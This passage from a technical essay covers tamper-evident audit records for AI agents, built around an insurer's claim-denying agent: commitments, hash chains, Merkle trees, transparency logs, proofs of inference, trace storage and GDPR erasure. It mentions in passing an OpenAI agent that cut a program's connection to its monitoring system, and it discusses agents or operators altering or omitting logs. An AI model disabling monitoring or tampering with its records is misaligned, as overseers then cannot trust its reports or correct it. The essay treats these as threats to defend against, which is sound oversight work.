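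NIST (2026) also said on December 3 that it remains confident in its post-quantum standards, but this adds little because NIST was responding to research that Anthropic had reported. Soghoian takes that research to be a separate, published result about lattices, the mathematics behind some of those standards.

AI may well produce better attacks on hash functions in time. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a new attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher, that has fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard version. SHA-256 also scrambles data in repeated rounds, so it has more in common with AES than with elliptic curves. The attack doesn't affect AES as people use it. Still, an insurer that expects disputes in twenty years could reasonably choose SHA-512, which raises the number of hashes the birthday method needs from about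 2^128 to about 2^256 and adds only 32 bytes to each commitment.

If Valsorda is right, the findings would threaten other parts of the scheme. Someone who could calculate discrete logarithms on a 256-bit curve could open Pedersen commitments on that curve to any number, although the commitments would still hide their contents. They could also forge the signature of any timestamping authority that used such a curve. Hash commitments would still be secure, but their timestamps might no longer prove when they were made.

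An insurer in this position should keep its commitments and renew its timestamps quickly. In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's existing plan to replace signatures that a quantum computer could break. Soghoian says NIST will soon publish a more aggressive timetable. For signatures, Valsorda recommends the post-quantum standard ML-DSA, with 3,072-bit RSA or the larger elliptic curve P-384 as stopgaps.

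Even prompt renewal may leave some doubt about timestamps from the past few months. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and nobody knows whether someone else made them earlier. A court may have to decide whether a signature from October 2026 was already forgeable when the insurer renewed it. The commitment printed on the homeowner's denial letter would then be very useful, because its date doesn't depend on a signature.

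## Building the record: what to commit, when and where to publish it

A commitment protects whatever bytes the insurer's software feeds into it, so most of the important decisions come before the hashing. The insurer has to settle what the record contains, who is able to commit to it and whether the agent has to wait. For each action, the software would do the following:

1. Assemble the record, which includes the reasoning trace and the action the agent proposes.
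2. Serialise the record, which means turning it into one exact sequence of bytes.
3. Compute the commitment with a fresh nonce.
4. Send the commitment and its public number to a service outside the company, which returns a signed receipt.
5. Release the action, but only if the receipt is valid.
6. Put the result in a second record that refers to the first, and commit to that too.
7. Publish both commitments at the anchor.

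An agent that acts ten times on one claim goes through this ten times, and each record covers the reasoning since the previous one.

### What goes into the record

For the denied water damage claim, the first record would hold:

- the exact version of the model and its settings
- the inputs, meaning the agent's instructions, the claim file, the policy wording and anything its tools returned
- the raw trace
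- the proposed action in full, such as "deny claim 4417, pay $0, send letter 12"
- any approvals, with the approver's name and what they saw

The second record would hold the result, preferably as the payment or mailing system reported it rather than as the agent described it.

The inputs may be more useful than the trace. If the payout target came from the agent's instructions, the committed instructions prove that they included the target, even if the trace never mentions it. Investigators also need the same inputs to rerun the claim and test the target's influence.

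It is easy to record an approval without recording exactly what was approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a firm whose policy requires a person to approve every emailed attachment. For one email, the agent's log shows that somebody clicked "confirm" in a chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no permission on record for that recipient and file, so the click doesn't satisfy the policy. Similarly, an insurance supervisor could reasonably approve 200 denials at once, but the approval should list all 200.

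It makes sense to commit to each field separately, with its own nonce, and then hash the list of commitments. The insurer can then show an auditor the agent's instructions without revealing the homeowner's file.

Serialisation can make an unaltered record fail its check. Two programs may put the same fields in a different order, or write 0.10 as 0.1, and then the hashes won't match. A published rule, RFC 8785, fixes the order and number format for JSON, the text format that most agent software uses. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a stricter binary format instead. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) links each record to the exact bytes of the one before and forbids software to reformat them before checking. Reasoning traces are long, messy text that nobody needs to regenerate, so this last approach suits them best,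 and the insurer should keep the original bytes.

### When the operator never sees the trace

An insurer that rents its model can't commit to a reasoning trace it never receives, so the model's developer would have to commit to it on the insurer's behalf.

When the model finishes, the developer's server could compute a commitment to the raw trace, sign it together with the model version, the request number and the visible answer, and return it with the encrypted copy of the reasoning. The insurer would put the developer's commitment into its own record in place of the trace. If the homeowner sued, the insurer would open its record and the developer would open the trace.

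Neither company could then replace the trace without the other's help. The insurer would need the developer's signature on a new one, and the developer would have to match a value the insurer has already published. They could still collude, but on the day of the denial neither has much reason to. The developer's main burden would be keeping the text and nonce for years, since hashing takes almost no compute.

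If the developer won't do this, the insurer can at least commit to the encrypted copy. Any later change to the encrypted bytes would then be detectable, but only the developer can decrypt them, and the insurer has to trust it to do so honestly. Some common encryption methods, including AES-GCM, let someone who plans ahead build a block that decrypts to two different texts under two different keys. Committing to the encrypted copy is still a decent stopgap, because a developer would have to prepare the fraud before anyone had complained.

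### Before the action or after it

Committing after the action is easier because the agent doesn't have to wait and one record can include the result. *COGITATOR Witness Protocol* (G, 2026) recommends registering a single hash for the whole run after the run ends.

But by then the insurer knows the outcome. If the agent accidentally paid $180,000 instead of $18,000, somebody has a motive to alter the trace before committing to it. The record may also never arrive, because the software crashed or because the agent interfered with it, as the OpenAI agent did when it removed a program's connection to the monitoring system.

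*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format, calls for two records of each action that moves money or changes something outside the system, in systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. The software must write one record before the action and another afterwards with the outcome, and label each as written before or after. The label proves little by itself, since software can write "before" at any time. An auditor also needs a timestamped receipt for the "before" record from an outside party, and a time for the action from another system, such as the bank's.

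A gate makes the order much harder to fake. Only the gate, not the agent, holds the password for the payment system. Before it releases a payment, it checks that the receipt is genuine, that nobody has used its number before, and that the requested payment matches the one in the committed record. Without the last check, an agent could get a receipt for paying $50 and use it to pay $50,000.

The gate also improves completeness, meaning that every action has a record, because the payment doesn't go through without one. Requiring a record before the agent can act is probably more reliable than relying on a written logging policy.

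However, the gate covers only actions that pass through it. The insurer would also need one on its mailing system, since a denial sends a letter but no money. An employee could still deny the claim by phone, and an agent that never processes a claim takes no action for a gate to stop. Zhao argues formally that a company can't establish that its record is complete, however carefully it signs and chains its own entries. That requires a record that somebody else writes and every relevant action must reach. In insurance, the homeowners have such a record in their denial letters. An auditor could collect 100 letters and look for 100 matching commitments.

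A gate also needs a rule for when the outside service is down. Under Chang and Chang's rules, software must withhold an action if the record is missing or unreadable. Bindschaedler and colleagues let actions proceed and accept a longer period in which someone could tamper with the log. An insurer should wait, since it can stop denying claims for an hour without hurting anyone, but an agent that reroutes ambulances should probably proceed.

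### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Publishing every commitment separately is possible, but it is often cheaper to publish one value that covers many. Suppose the insurer's agent handles four claims on Tuesday, with commitments C1 to C4. In a hash chain, each step mixes the next commitment with the hash before it:

h1 = H(C1)
h2 = H(h1 || C2)
h3 = H(h2 || C3)
h4 = H(h3 || C4)

The insurer publishes h4 on Tuesday night. If a manager replaces the second record on Friday, C2 changes, and so do h2, h3 and h4, so the new h4 doesn't match the published one. Deleting a record or swapping two of them also causes a mismatch.

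A hash chain that stays inside the company protects very little, because whoever controls the database can recompute all four hashes in microseconds. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, has such a chain, and according to its documentation, only an outside anchor would expose someone who rewrote the whole table. Sahu adds that someone can delete records from the end. If the insurer shows only the first three claims and h3, the hashes still match, and the auditor needs the published h4 to know that there was a fourth claim.

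A chain is also clumsy for checking a single claim. An auditor who wants to verify one record out of 100,000 has to recompute every later step. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing in pairs:

L1 = H(C1), L2 = H(C2), L3 = H(C3), L4 = H(C4)
P = H(L1 || L2)
Q = H(L3 || L4)
root = H(P || Q)

The insurer publishes only the root. To prove that the third claim was in Tuesday's batch, it opens C3 and provides an inclusion proof, which consists of two more values, L4 and P. The auditor hashes C3 to get L3, joins it with L4 to get Q, joins P with Q, and compares the result with the published root. The proof reveals nothing about the other homeowners' claims, and it stays short as the batch grows. For 100,000 records it takes 17 hashes, or 544 bytes.

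If the insurer publishes only the root, it can commit to several accounts of one decision without anyone noticing. The tree could contain three different records for claim 4417, each with a valid inclusion proof. So the insurer also has to publish the list of numbers and commitments, which is about 4 megabytes for 100,000 records.

### Where to publish

A timestamping authority is the simplest anchor. It usually answers within a second, and *Mandato* (2026) notes that under EU law a timestamp from a "qualified" provider carries a presumption of integrity. But an ordinary authority doesn't publish what it has signed, so an insurer could get timestamps for fifty different accounts of the denial and show the court only one.

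A transparency log is a public list, run by an outside organisation, to which entries can be added but never removed. Web browsers already rely on such logs to catch fraudulent website certificates. The log gives the insurer a receipt at once and adds the commitment to a Merkle tree soon afterwards. Anyone can download the list, look for two entries numbered 4417, and check that today's list still contains all of yesterday's, but these checks only help if someone does them. The organisation running the log could show different lists to different people, so outsiders also have to compare the roots they have received.

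No single organisation controls a public blockchain, because thousands of computers hold copies of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues favour it for disputes between companies because it was the only anchor they compared that doesn't require both sides to agree beforehand on whom to trust. That helps if an American company's agent orders from a Korean company's agent and the companies later disagree about the order. This advantage matters less to a homeowner, because an insurance regulator could name a log that every insurer must use.

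For the insurer, the best choice seems to be publishing the commitment in a transparency log and also printing it on the denial letter. If the insurer ran the log itself, everyone would have to trust the insurer, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out.

The December announcements about cryptography also bear on how records are signed. Sharif's format uses the elliptic curve P-256, Sahu's uses Ed25519, and Ethereum accounts use a third curve of about the same size. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, someone could forge new entries in the insurer's name under any of the three.

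### The Agent Flight Recorder

The most useful measurements of cost come from the Agent Flight Recorder, a prototype of about 1,500 lines that Bindschaedler and colleagues described in September 2026. It sits between an agent and its tools. For each action it records eight things:

- the action the model proposed
- which rules the software checked
- who approved it
- what command ran
- what changed
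- which sources the agent had used
- which version of the code was running
- which other agent, if any, had asked for the action

The recorder links these events in a hash chain and groups every 100 of them into a Merkle tree. It then combines each tree's root with the previous root and posts the resulting 32 bytes to a blockchain.

Recording an event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes in total, compared with about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for writing the same event to a plain text log. Roughly one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the software had to seal a batch and sign a transaction. Even that is much less than the seconds or minutes a model spends reasoning about a claim.

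Posting 100,000 events to a cheap secondary network built on top of Ethereum, with one post per hundred events, would cost about $2.30. The researchers estimate $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They calculated the lower figure by measuring the computing work on a test network and multiplying it by assumed prices for the secondary network. Posting every ten events would raise that figure to about $23, still a fraction of a cent per claim.

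In the tampering tests, the researchers edited, deleted or swapped events at ten places in a log of 10,000 events, and also tried presenting a second version of the log. None of this tampering was detectable with the plain log. Of the edits, deletions and swaps, the hash chain missed only those affecting the last event. Adding Merkle trees caught these, and adding the blockchain exposed the second version of the log, bringing the detection rate to 100%. This result was expected from the mathematics, so the tests mainly show that the code works.

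The tests covered only events that had reached the recorder. The design explicitly does not aim for completeness, and an action that bypasses the recorder is not recorded. An intruder can also rewrite the newest entries before their batch is sealed. At one event per second and 100 events per batch, that window lasts up to 100 seconds. A gate that requires an outside receipt for each action would close most of that window, but the agent would have to wait for a reply each time.

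### Whether to leave the reasoning out

The Agent Flight Recorder deliberately omits reasoning traces, and Bindschaedler and colleagues give three reasons.

A commitment works on any bytes, so their objection that traces aren't stable across developers and model versions doesn't apply to it. The objection would be a good one against a database that had to search every trace in the same way. If anything, instability is a reason to commit, since nobody can count on getting the same trace by running the model again.

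They also raise intellectual property and privacy concerns, which are serious reasons not to leave readable traces unprotected, but a commitment reveals nothing useful about the text. The recorder already encrypts sensitive tool data and logs only a hash, and it could do the same with the trace. Somebody would still have to store the trace securely, which is a real burden.

Their remaining reason is that developers' contracts may forbid customers to log reasoning. This is the hardest objection to get around for an insurer that rents its model, since it usually can't see the trace anyway. But such a contract is a reason for the developer to make the commitment, and the insurer would receive only 32 bytes that it couldn't read.

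So none of the three objections is a strong reason not to commit to traces. A better reason is that a trace may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its decision, but the researchers don't mention this.

Some other designs include more of the reasoning, though fewer than one might expect. Chang and Chang's TRACE format records what was claimed, the evidence for it, the objections, what is missing and a verdict. But it stores an account that somebody constructs from the reasoning, possibly with another call to a language model, rather than the raw text. In a dispute, that account is closer to an early explanation than to the trace itself. A model sorting two pages of reasoning into premises and objections might easily leave out a line about a payout target. The insurer could use TRACE as long as it also commits to the raw trace.

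G's protocol commits to the agent's inputs, tool requests and outputs, and usefully includes attempts that the rules blocked. It has no field specifically for reasoning, so it covers the trace only if the software saves it among the outputs. The protocol also requires a replayed run to produce an identical final hash. The hashed files include the run's start and finish times, so an honest replay on another day would fail unless the software copied the old times.

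Sharif's format has an optional field for a hash of the reasoning, but the hash has no nonce, so a short record like the insurer's would be easy to guess. A nonce would be easy to add, preferably before people start using the format.

These three proposed formats, from G, Sharif and Sahu, are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets many of the internet's technical standards. All three are individual submissions that the IETF has not adopted, and G's draft expired in October 2026. An insurer that advertises "IETF-compliant agent logging" because it uses one of these formats would be misleading its customers.

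### Showing that the model wrote the text

None of this shows that the model wrote the committed trace. There are four main ways to check whether it did, and some require far more resources than others.

The easiest safeguard is to have someone else keep a record. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the software that passes messages between a model and its tools. This software usually writes the only log. They made one such program falsify its log in 28 runs, by leaving out a reply from the model or inventing a sentence, and the program's own hash chain still verified every time. When the researchers altered one item in a log, even careful readers often missed it. Among AI readers that didn't raise many false alarms, the best noticed the change about half the time, and a panel of people noticed it 37% of the time.

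They then kept a second log outside the program, at the points where it contacted the model and the tools, and compared the two logs. In one set of tests, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 clean logs. It also revealed a fault that nobody had planted in SWE-agent, a popular program that was silently leaving out some of the model's replies.

So neither the agent nor the software that runs it must be able to write to the log. For hidden reasoning, the developer is the only outsider who can keep such a log, which is another reason to have the developer sign the commitment. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent researcher's design for checking rented models, objects that a signed receipt is only a statement by the party under suspicion. That is right if the worry is that the developer secretly substituted a cheaper model. But in the homeowner's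 case the suspect is the insurer, and the developer's signature is good evidence against an insurer that swaps the trace.

Attested hardware offers some protection against the developer as well. Certain chips can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement identifying that program. If the program both generates the trace and computes the commitment, nobody at the company can edit the text in between. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe this as fast, but it requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and in the design of the sealed area. Song adds that this approach ties the scheme to particular graphics chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

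A checker could also run the model again on the original inputs and the committed text, and test whether the model would plausibly have produced each word at that point. Generating a fresh trace and looking for an exact match is unreliable, because tiny rounding differences depend on what else the computer was processing at the time, and one changed word can change everything after it. The result of the check is therefore probabilistic. The check also requires the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the full inputs and ideally the random seed. An outside auditor can have all of these for a downloadable model but not for a rented one. If the developer has since retired the model, nobody may have them.

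### Zero-knowledge proofs

The most ambitious option is a mathematical proof that a particular model, given particular inputs, produced a particular text. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it hides the model's weights. These proofs used to be far too expensive for large models, but they have improved quickly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves that every word of a text came from a downloadable model with 32 billion parameters. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, the proof takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics card and costs 6.4 cents.

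That is 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Doing it for every claim would be wasteful, since the insurer needs a proof only for the few that end in court. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) suggests how to split the work. For a model with 7 billion parameters, committing to all the intermediate numbers in the computation took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with an older system took 388 seconds. An operator could commit to everything when the agent acts and prove only what somebody later challenges.

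Price is therefore no longer the main obstacle. Solberg's method works only if the insurer was already running a version of the model that uses whole numbers throughout. That version scored 81.8% on a standard knowledge test, against 83.2% for the original. The proof is about 135 megabytes and isn't zero-knowledge. Around 19,000 proofs would leak enough to reconstruct the weights, so no developer would use the method for a secret model.

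Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and has handled a model with 400 billion parameters. But Solberg reports that it works on stretches of 1,024 tokens, which is shorter than many insurance policies, and that by default each proof checks a single token. A reply that somebody has cut short still passes, which would be a serious weakness in a dispute about a missing line.

Song's own design checks rented models as companies run them by testing random samples of the computation. With the default settings, a developer could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. That may be enough to catch a company that quietly serves a cheaper model, but it is useless for a reasoning trace, where the whole case may depend on one sentence. Lowering the limit to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation and would still let a developer remove a sentence.

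For the next few years, a developer's signature is likely to be the practical choice for rented models, and reruns or full proofs for downloadable ones. Even a flawless proof shows only that the model produced the text from the inputs it received. An insurer could write a paragraph about policy exclusions, instruct the model to copy it, and obtain a valid proof that the model generated every word. An auditor would catch this by reading the instructions, if the insurer had committed to those as well.

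## Storing the traces: volume, privacy and deletion

Nobody can recover a trace from its commitment, so an auditor needs the original text and the nonce. If the insurer has lost either one, the published value proves only that some record existed on the day of the denial. The nonce is easy to overlook because it is only 32 bytes, but an insurer that loses its nonces can't link any of its archived traces to the values it published.

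Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their recorder. Posting hashes to a blockchain doesn't keep the text available, so the companies involved need a separate arrangement for storing it and deciding who may see it.

### How much space the traces need

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and each one follows 5,000 tokens of reasoning. A token is a word or part of a word, and in English it takes up about four bytes:

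1,000,000 × 5,000 × 4 bytes = 20 GB a day

That is 7.3 TB a year. The Agent Flight Recorder's 512-byte records, which leave out the reasoning, would come to about 0.5 GB a day, or 187 GB a year. So keeping the traces multiplies the volume by about 40.

Storage is still cheap. Ordinary cloud storage usually lists at roughly two cents per gigabyte per month. At that price, a year of traces costs $146 a month to keep, and a year of the short records costs less than $4. Slow archive storage costs perhaps a twentieth as much. These figures leave out backups and retrieval, but storage would still be cheap at ten times the cost. Most insurers also need far less storage. One that handles 2,000 claims a day, with ten actions on each, would generate 0.4 GB of reasoning a day and pay about $3 a month to store a year of it.

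The inputs take up more room. If each of the million actions also involves 50,000 tokens of policy wording, letters and tool results, those add 200 GB a day, ten times as much as the reasoning. Ten photographs of a wet ceiling, at 3 MB each, take up as much space as 1,500 traces.

Much of this is duplication, though. The insurer already has the photographs in its claims system, and thousands of homeowners have the same policy wording. The insurer can store each file once and put its hash in the record, which identifies exactly which version the agent received. Conversation history is also duplicated, because a model usually receives the whole conversation again at every step. If each of ten steps adds 5,000 tokens, storing every input in full takes 275,000 tokens, while storing only the new text takes 50,000.

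However, the claims department may delete the photographs on a different schedule, leaving the trace with a hash of something that no longer exists. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a post on a security blog, suggests that companies short of space hash everything and keep full copies of whatever is hardest to reconstruct, mainly search results and the agent's stored memories. That is sensible for a company with petabytes of inputs, but an insurer with a storage bill of a few hundred dollars a month should just keep the files.

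### What a trace may contain

Privacy is a much better reason than cost to hesitate about keeping traces. The homeowner's trace might contain a name, an address and the fact that the homeowner was in hospital when the pipe burst. The model could also easily write that the homeowner seems short of money and has probably exaggerated the damage. That guess may be wrong, and the homeowner can't dispute it because it doesn't appear in the denial letter.

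European law treats such a guess as personal data if the insurer can tell who it is about. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board of Europe's data-protection regulators, information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. One of the board's examples is the value of a house when someone uses it to work out the owner's taxes. By that reasoning, a plumber's report about a pipe is personal data once the insurer uses it to decide what to pay the pipe's owner.

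An archive would also add to the developer's worries about rivals training on its traces and about dangerous information in them. A million actions a day would produce about 1.8 trillion tokens of reasoning a year, and an archive of that size would be a very attractive target for theft.

The agent may also repeat legal advice in its reasoning if it reads an inbox that includes an email from the insurer's lawyer. Legal privilege normally lets the insurer keep that advice from the homeowner, but handing over the whole trace could reveal it. If the insurer commits to each paragraph separately, using a different nonce for each, it can withhold one paragraph and open the rest. The auditor will see that a paragraph is missing, and a judge can read it privately to find out whether it contains legal advice or a payout target.

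### Whether a hash is personal data

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an insurer with customers in the EU must erase personal data once it no longer needs them for their original purpose and any legally required retention period has ended. People can also request erasure. These rules seem to be a serious problem for a scheme that relies on a public list from which nobody can remove anything.

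The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), finalised in July, deal with almost the same problem. The board says that technical impossibility doesn't excuse a company from complying with the GDPR, and that a company can't automatically keep data for as long as the blockchain exists. It advises companies to store the data off the blockchain and publish only a proof that it existed, such as a commitment. A transparency log differs from the blockchains the board had in mind because it has a single operator, but the same advice makes sense there.

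The board also says that a hash of personal data is itself personal data, even with a long random salt (another name for a nonce), and so are any identifiers published with it. This is easy to understand for an unsalted hash, since the homeowner's short record would be easy to guess, but less obvious for a properly made commitment, which looks like random characters to everyone except the insurer.

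In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the EU's highest court held that coded data, in which codes replace names, aren't personal data for everyone in all cases. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments, then sent some of the comments in coded form to the consultancy Deloitte. The court said that someone with no realistic way to identify the people behind the codes may be holding anonymous data. But it also held that the SRB's duty to tell the commenters who would receive their data depended on what the SRB itself could identify when it collected the comments, not on what Deloitte could identify.

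For the denied claim, this probably means that the published commitment is personal data for the insurer, which has the text and the nonce, and anonymous for a stranger who downloads the log. The log's operator is a harder case. Under the EDPB's draft, regulators judge a company that acts independently by its own ability to identify people, and a company that handles data on somebody else's behalf by its client's ability. An insurer therefore can't escape the GDPR by hiring a storage company and giving it only data that the company can't read. The insurer should also tell homeowners at the start who will receive their data, even if the recipients will see only hashes.

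The European Commission has proposed changing the legal definition of personal data to follow the court's approach, and the National Law Review reported in February 2026 that the regulators were uneasy about the proposal. Until the definition is settled, the safest policy is to treat every commitment as personal data for as long as its nonce exists.

### Destroying the key

The insurer can comply with an erasure request without changing the public log if it has encrypted each trace, together with its nonce, under a separate key. Suppose the second of the four homeowners whose claims the agent handled on Tuesday asks for erasure and is entitled to it. The insurer destroys the key for that record and any other copy of the nonce. Every encrypted copy of the trace, including those on old backup tapes, immediately becomes unreadable.

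The chain still works because its second step, h2 = H(h1 || C2), used the commitment and not the text. C2 remains in the log, so h2, h3 and h4 stay the same, and the other three records still pass their checks. The EDPB describes this outcome with approval. The leftover entry has lost its meaning, but others can still use it to verify the integrity of the entries around it.

The board gives its strongest assurance for commitments that are perfectly hiding, such as Pedersen commitments. It says that once the text and nonce are gone, nobody can recover or even recognise the original data. For salted hashes it adds conditions, including that nobody has broken the algorithm and that the salt was well chosen and never leaked. Doubling the nonce from 32 bytes to 64 would make the practical difference between the two methods tiny, so it would be a mistake to choose Pedersen commitments for the stronger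 assurance alone, especially given current doubts about elliptic curves.

If the insurer published the claim number 4417 next to the commitment and still has a database linking 4417 to the homeowner, the log entry still concerns an identifiable person. It would be better for the insurer to publish numbers with no other meaning, and to delete the table linking them to claims when it deletes the nonce.

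Sharif's logging format handles erasure less well. It replaces the erased record with a "tombstone", which breaks the link to the next record, so the software has to store the old record's hash and tell auditors to accept the break. It can also keep a fingerprint of everything that was erased, including the reasoning, which Sharif presents as a way to prove after erasure that the content existed. But neither this fingerprint nor the format's hash of the reasoning has a nonce, so a former employee could work out what the homeowner's short record said after the insurer had erased it.

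Destroying a key can also fail to erase a record if the key can be recalculated. The Agent Flight Recorder derives each record's key from a batch key, and each batch key from a master key, so the company has to protect only one secret. But anyone with the batch key can recalculate a record's key after it has been destroyed. Bindschaedler and colleagues point this out and conclude that real erasure requires destroying or replacing the batch's key material. Their formula suggests that even this isn't enough while the master key survives, because the batch key can be recalculated from it.

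A random key for each record avoids the problem. The insurer keeps the keys in a table, encrypted under a master key, and erases a record by deleting its row. Keys and nonces for a million records take only 64 MB. Old backups of the table have to expire quickly, perhaps within a month, or the insurer could restore a key it claims to have destroyed.

### Erasure also destroys the evidence

All of this helps privacy but severely hampers an audit. Once the nonce is gone, nobody can show that a surviving copy of the trace matches the commitment. If an employee finds a printout with the line about the payout target, it will therefore be of limited use as evidence.

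An insurer that wants to hide that line can delete the 32-byte key and cite privacy law as the reason, without having to break SHA-256. The rules about who can delete a key therefore matter as much as the choice of hash function, because the scheme makes altering a trace practically impossible but leaves deleting one about as easy as before, though more noticeable.

The GDPR is less of an obstacle to keeping evidence than companies sometimes suggest. The right to erasure doesn't apply to data a company needs to bring or defend a legal claim. A homeowner planning to sue can also ask the insurer to keep data it would otherwise delete. But homeowners who ask for erasure may not realise they are asking the insurer to destroy their best evidence, and the insurer should have to tell them.

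Every deletion should leave its own record. The insurer could log the number of the erased record, the date and the reason, and keep the erasure request that prompted it. An auditor who found 300 erasures in the week after a newspaper story about payout targets would at least know to question them.

Corrections raise a similar but smaller problem. If the agent wrongly wrote that the homeowner reported the damage late, the homeowner can ask for a correction, but editing the trace would make it fail its check. The EDPB accepts that adding a later entry that cancels the earlier one can sometimes be enough. That seems right for a trace, because the original entry is still an accurate record of what the agent wrote.

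### Who should hold the text and the keys

| Arrangement | Who can read the trace | Who can destroy it alone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | The insurer | The insurer | The insurer has the strongest motive to lose it |
| Developer only | The developer | The developer | The developer has little reason to keep it for years |
| Independent escrow | The escrow company | The escrow company | One break-in could expose every client's traces |
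| Key split among three parties | Any two of them | Nobody | Two of them could collude |

Leaving everything with the insurer is the simplest option but the worst for the homeowner. An insurer that rents its model would hold only the encrypted block.

The developer is a better choice to hold the traces in a dispute about one insurance claim, because it has little stake in who wins. It is a poor choice when people are asking what the developer's own model did, as they were after the Hugging Face attack. An independent escrow company, which holds material for others and releases it under agreed terms, has no stake in either kind of dispute. But it would hold reasoning from many companies, which would make it an obvious target for thieves.

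Splitting the key avoids depending on any one of them. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key as a point on a line. In a toy version the key is 7 and the arithmetic wraps around at 11. The developer's software picks a random step, say 4, and adds it repeatedly to get three shares:

7 + 4 = 0, 7 + 8 = 4, 7 + 12 = 8

The insurer gets 0, the developer 4 and the escrow company 8. Any two of them can work out the step between shares and use it to find the key. For example, the insurer and the developer see that the step is 4, so they subtract 4 from the insurer's 0 to get −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The insurer alone learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key, some step would have produced a share of 0.

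If there are n shares and any k of them recover the key, then it takes k holders to read the trace and n − k + 1 to destroy it. With two out of three, both numbers are two. Requiring all three shares would give the homeowner more privacy, but any one holder could then destroy the evidence by deleting its share. Two out of three seems about right for an insurance claim, because the insurer cannot read or destroy the trace alone.

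Under this arrangement, two holders have to cooperate to erase a record, so their contracts need a deadline for doing it. The encrypted text needs at least two copies in different places, because the key is useless if the text is lost. Because the developer's servers generated the trace, the developer also has to delete its own readable copy and the unsplit key, and nobody outside can really confirm that it has.

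### When a court demands the master key

Separate keys let an insurer open the homeowner's trace without exposing anyone else's. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that in their scheme this works only while everyone cooperates. If a court orders the company to hand over a batch key, whoever receives it can calculate the key for every record in the batch. At their default setting, a dispute about one denied claim could expose 99 other records, and handing over the master key would expose every record in all batches.

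Random keys alone don't fix this, because the master key still unlocks the whole table. They do limit the damage, because a record can't be decrypted once the insurer has deleted its row. Splitting each record's key separately between two holders helps more, because there is then no master key to demand. A court that wants one trace has to ask both holders for their shares of that record's key. The court could still order them to open everything, and cryptography can't prevent that, but the insurer's lawyers could offer exactly what the case requires without opening the rest of the archive.

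### Thirty days, zero days and six months

The trace text may be deleted long before anyone argues about keys. According to Darinor, OpenAI's published default for business customers who use its API is to keep data for 30 days. The homeowner sued eight months after the denial, when a 30-day retention period would already have ended.

Some customers ask for zero data retention, which means the model provider doesn't store prompts and outputs after processing them, with exceptions that vary by provider. Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to want this, since data that nobody stores can't leak. But it also leaves the developer with no trace to produce later.

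Zero data retention and commitments can still coexist in principle. The developer could compute the commitment, put the nonce and the trace into the encrypted block that it already returns to the insurer, and delete its own copy. The insurer would then store the trace without being able to read it, and the developer would keep only the key, which it would have to promise to hold for years. Either company could make the trace unrecoverable by losing what it holds, which is a good reason to give an escrow company a copy of the block and to split the key.

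The EU's AI Act sets a longer minimum, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the company that provides the system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. *Record-Keeping*, draft compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP, explains that Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system.

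These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since July 27 of that year postponed them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment, and August 2, 2028 for AI covered by Annex I, which deals with regulated products such as medical devices. Sharif's draft came out three weeks after the amendment took effect but still gives the August 2026 date. It recommends keeping logs for 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others, to leave time for audits and investigations.

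### Whether the AI Act covers reasoning text

The Act doesn't clearly require anyone to keep a reasoning trace. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks, monitoring the system after its release and monitoring its operation. The aai-institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* lists what companies typically log now, which is inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, but not reasoning. The paper argues that such logs are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together, but its main concern is how people delegate to the system and supervise it.

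A regulator could fairly argue that a trace is relevant to monitoring a system that reasons before it acts, but a company has to keep only the logs it controls. An insurer that rents its model doesn't control the raw trace. The developer does, but it may count only as the supplier of a general-purpose model and not as the provider of the insurer's claims system. It could easily turn out that neither company has to keep the trace.

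The Act probably doesn't cover the homeowner's claim, because the only insurance uses listed in Annex III are risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, and this dispute is about water damage. The Act also doesn't require cryptographic protection for the logs it does cover. An insurer would therefore keep verifiable traces only if it chose to, or if a contract, a court or an insurance regulator required it.

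### A retention period for the insurer

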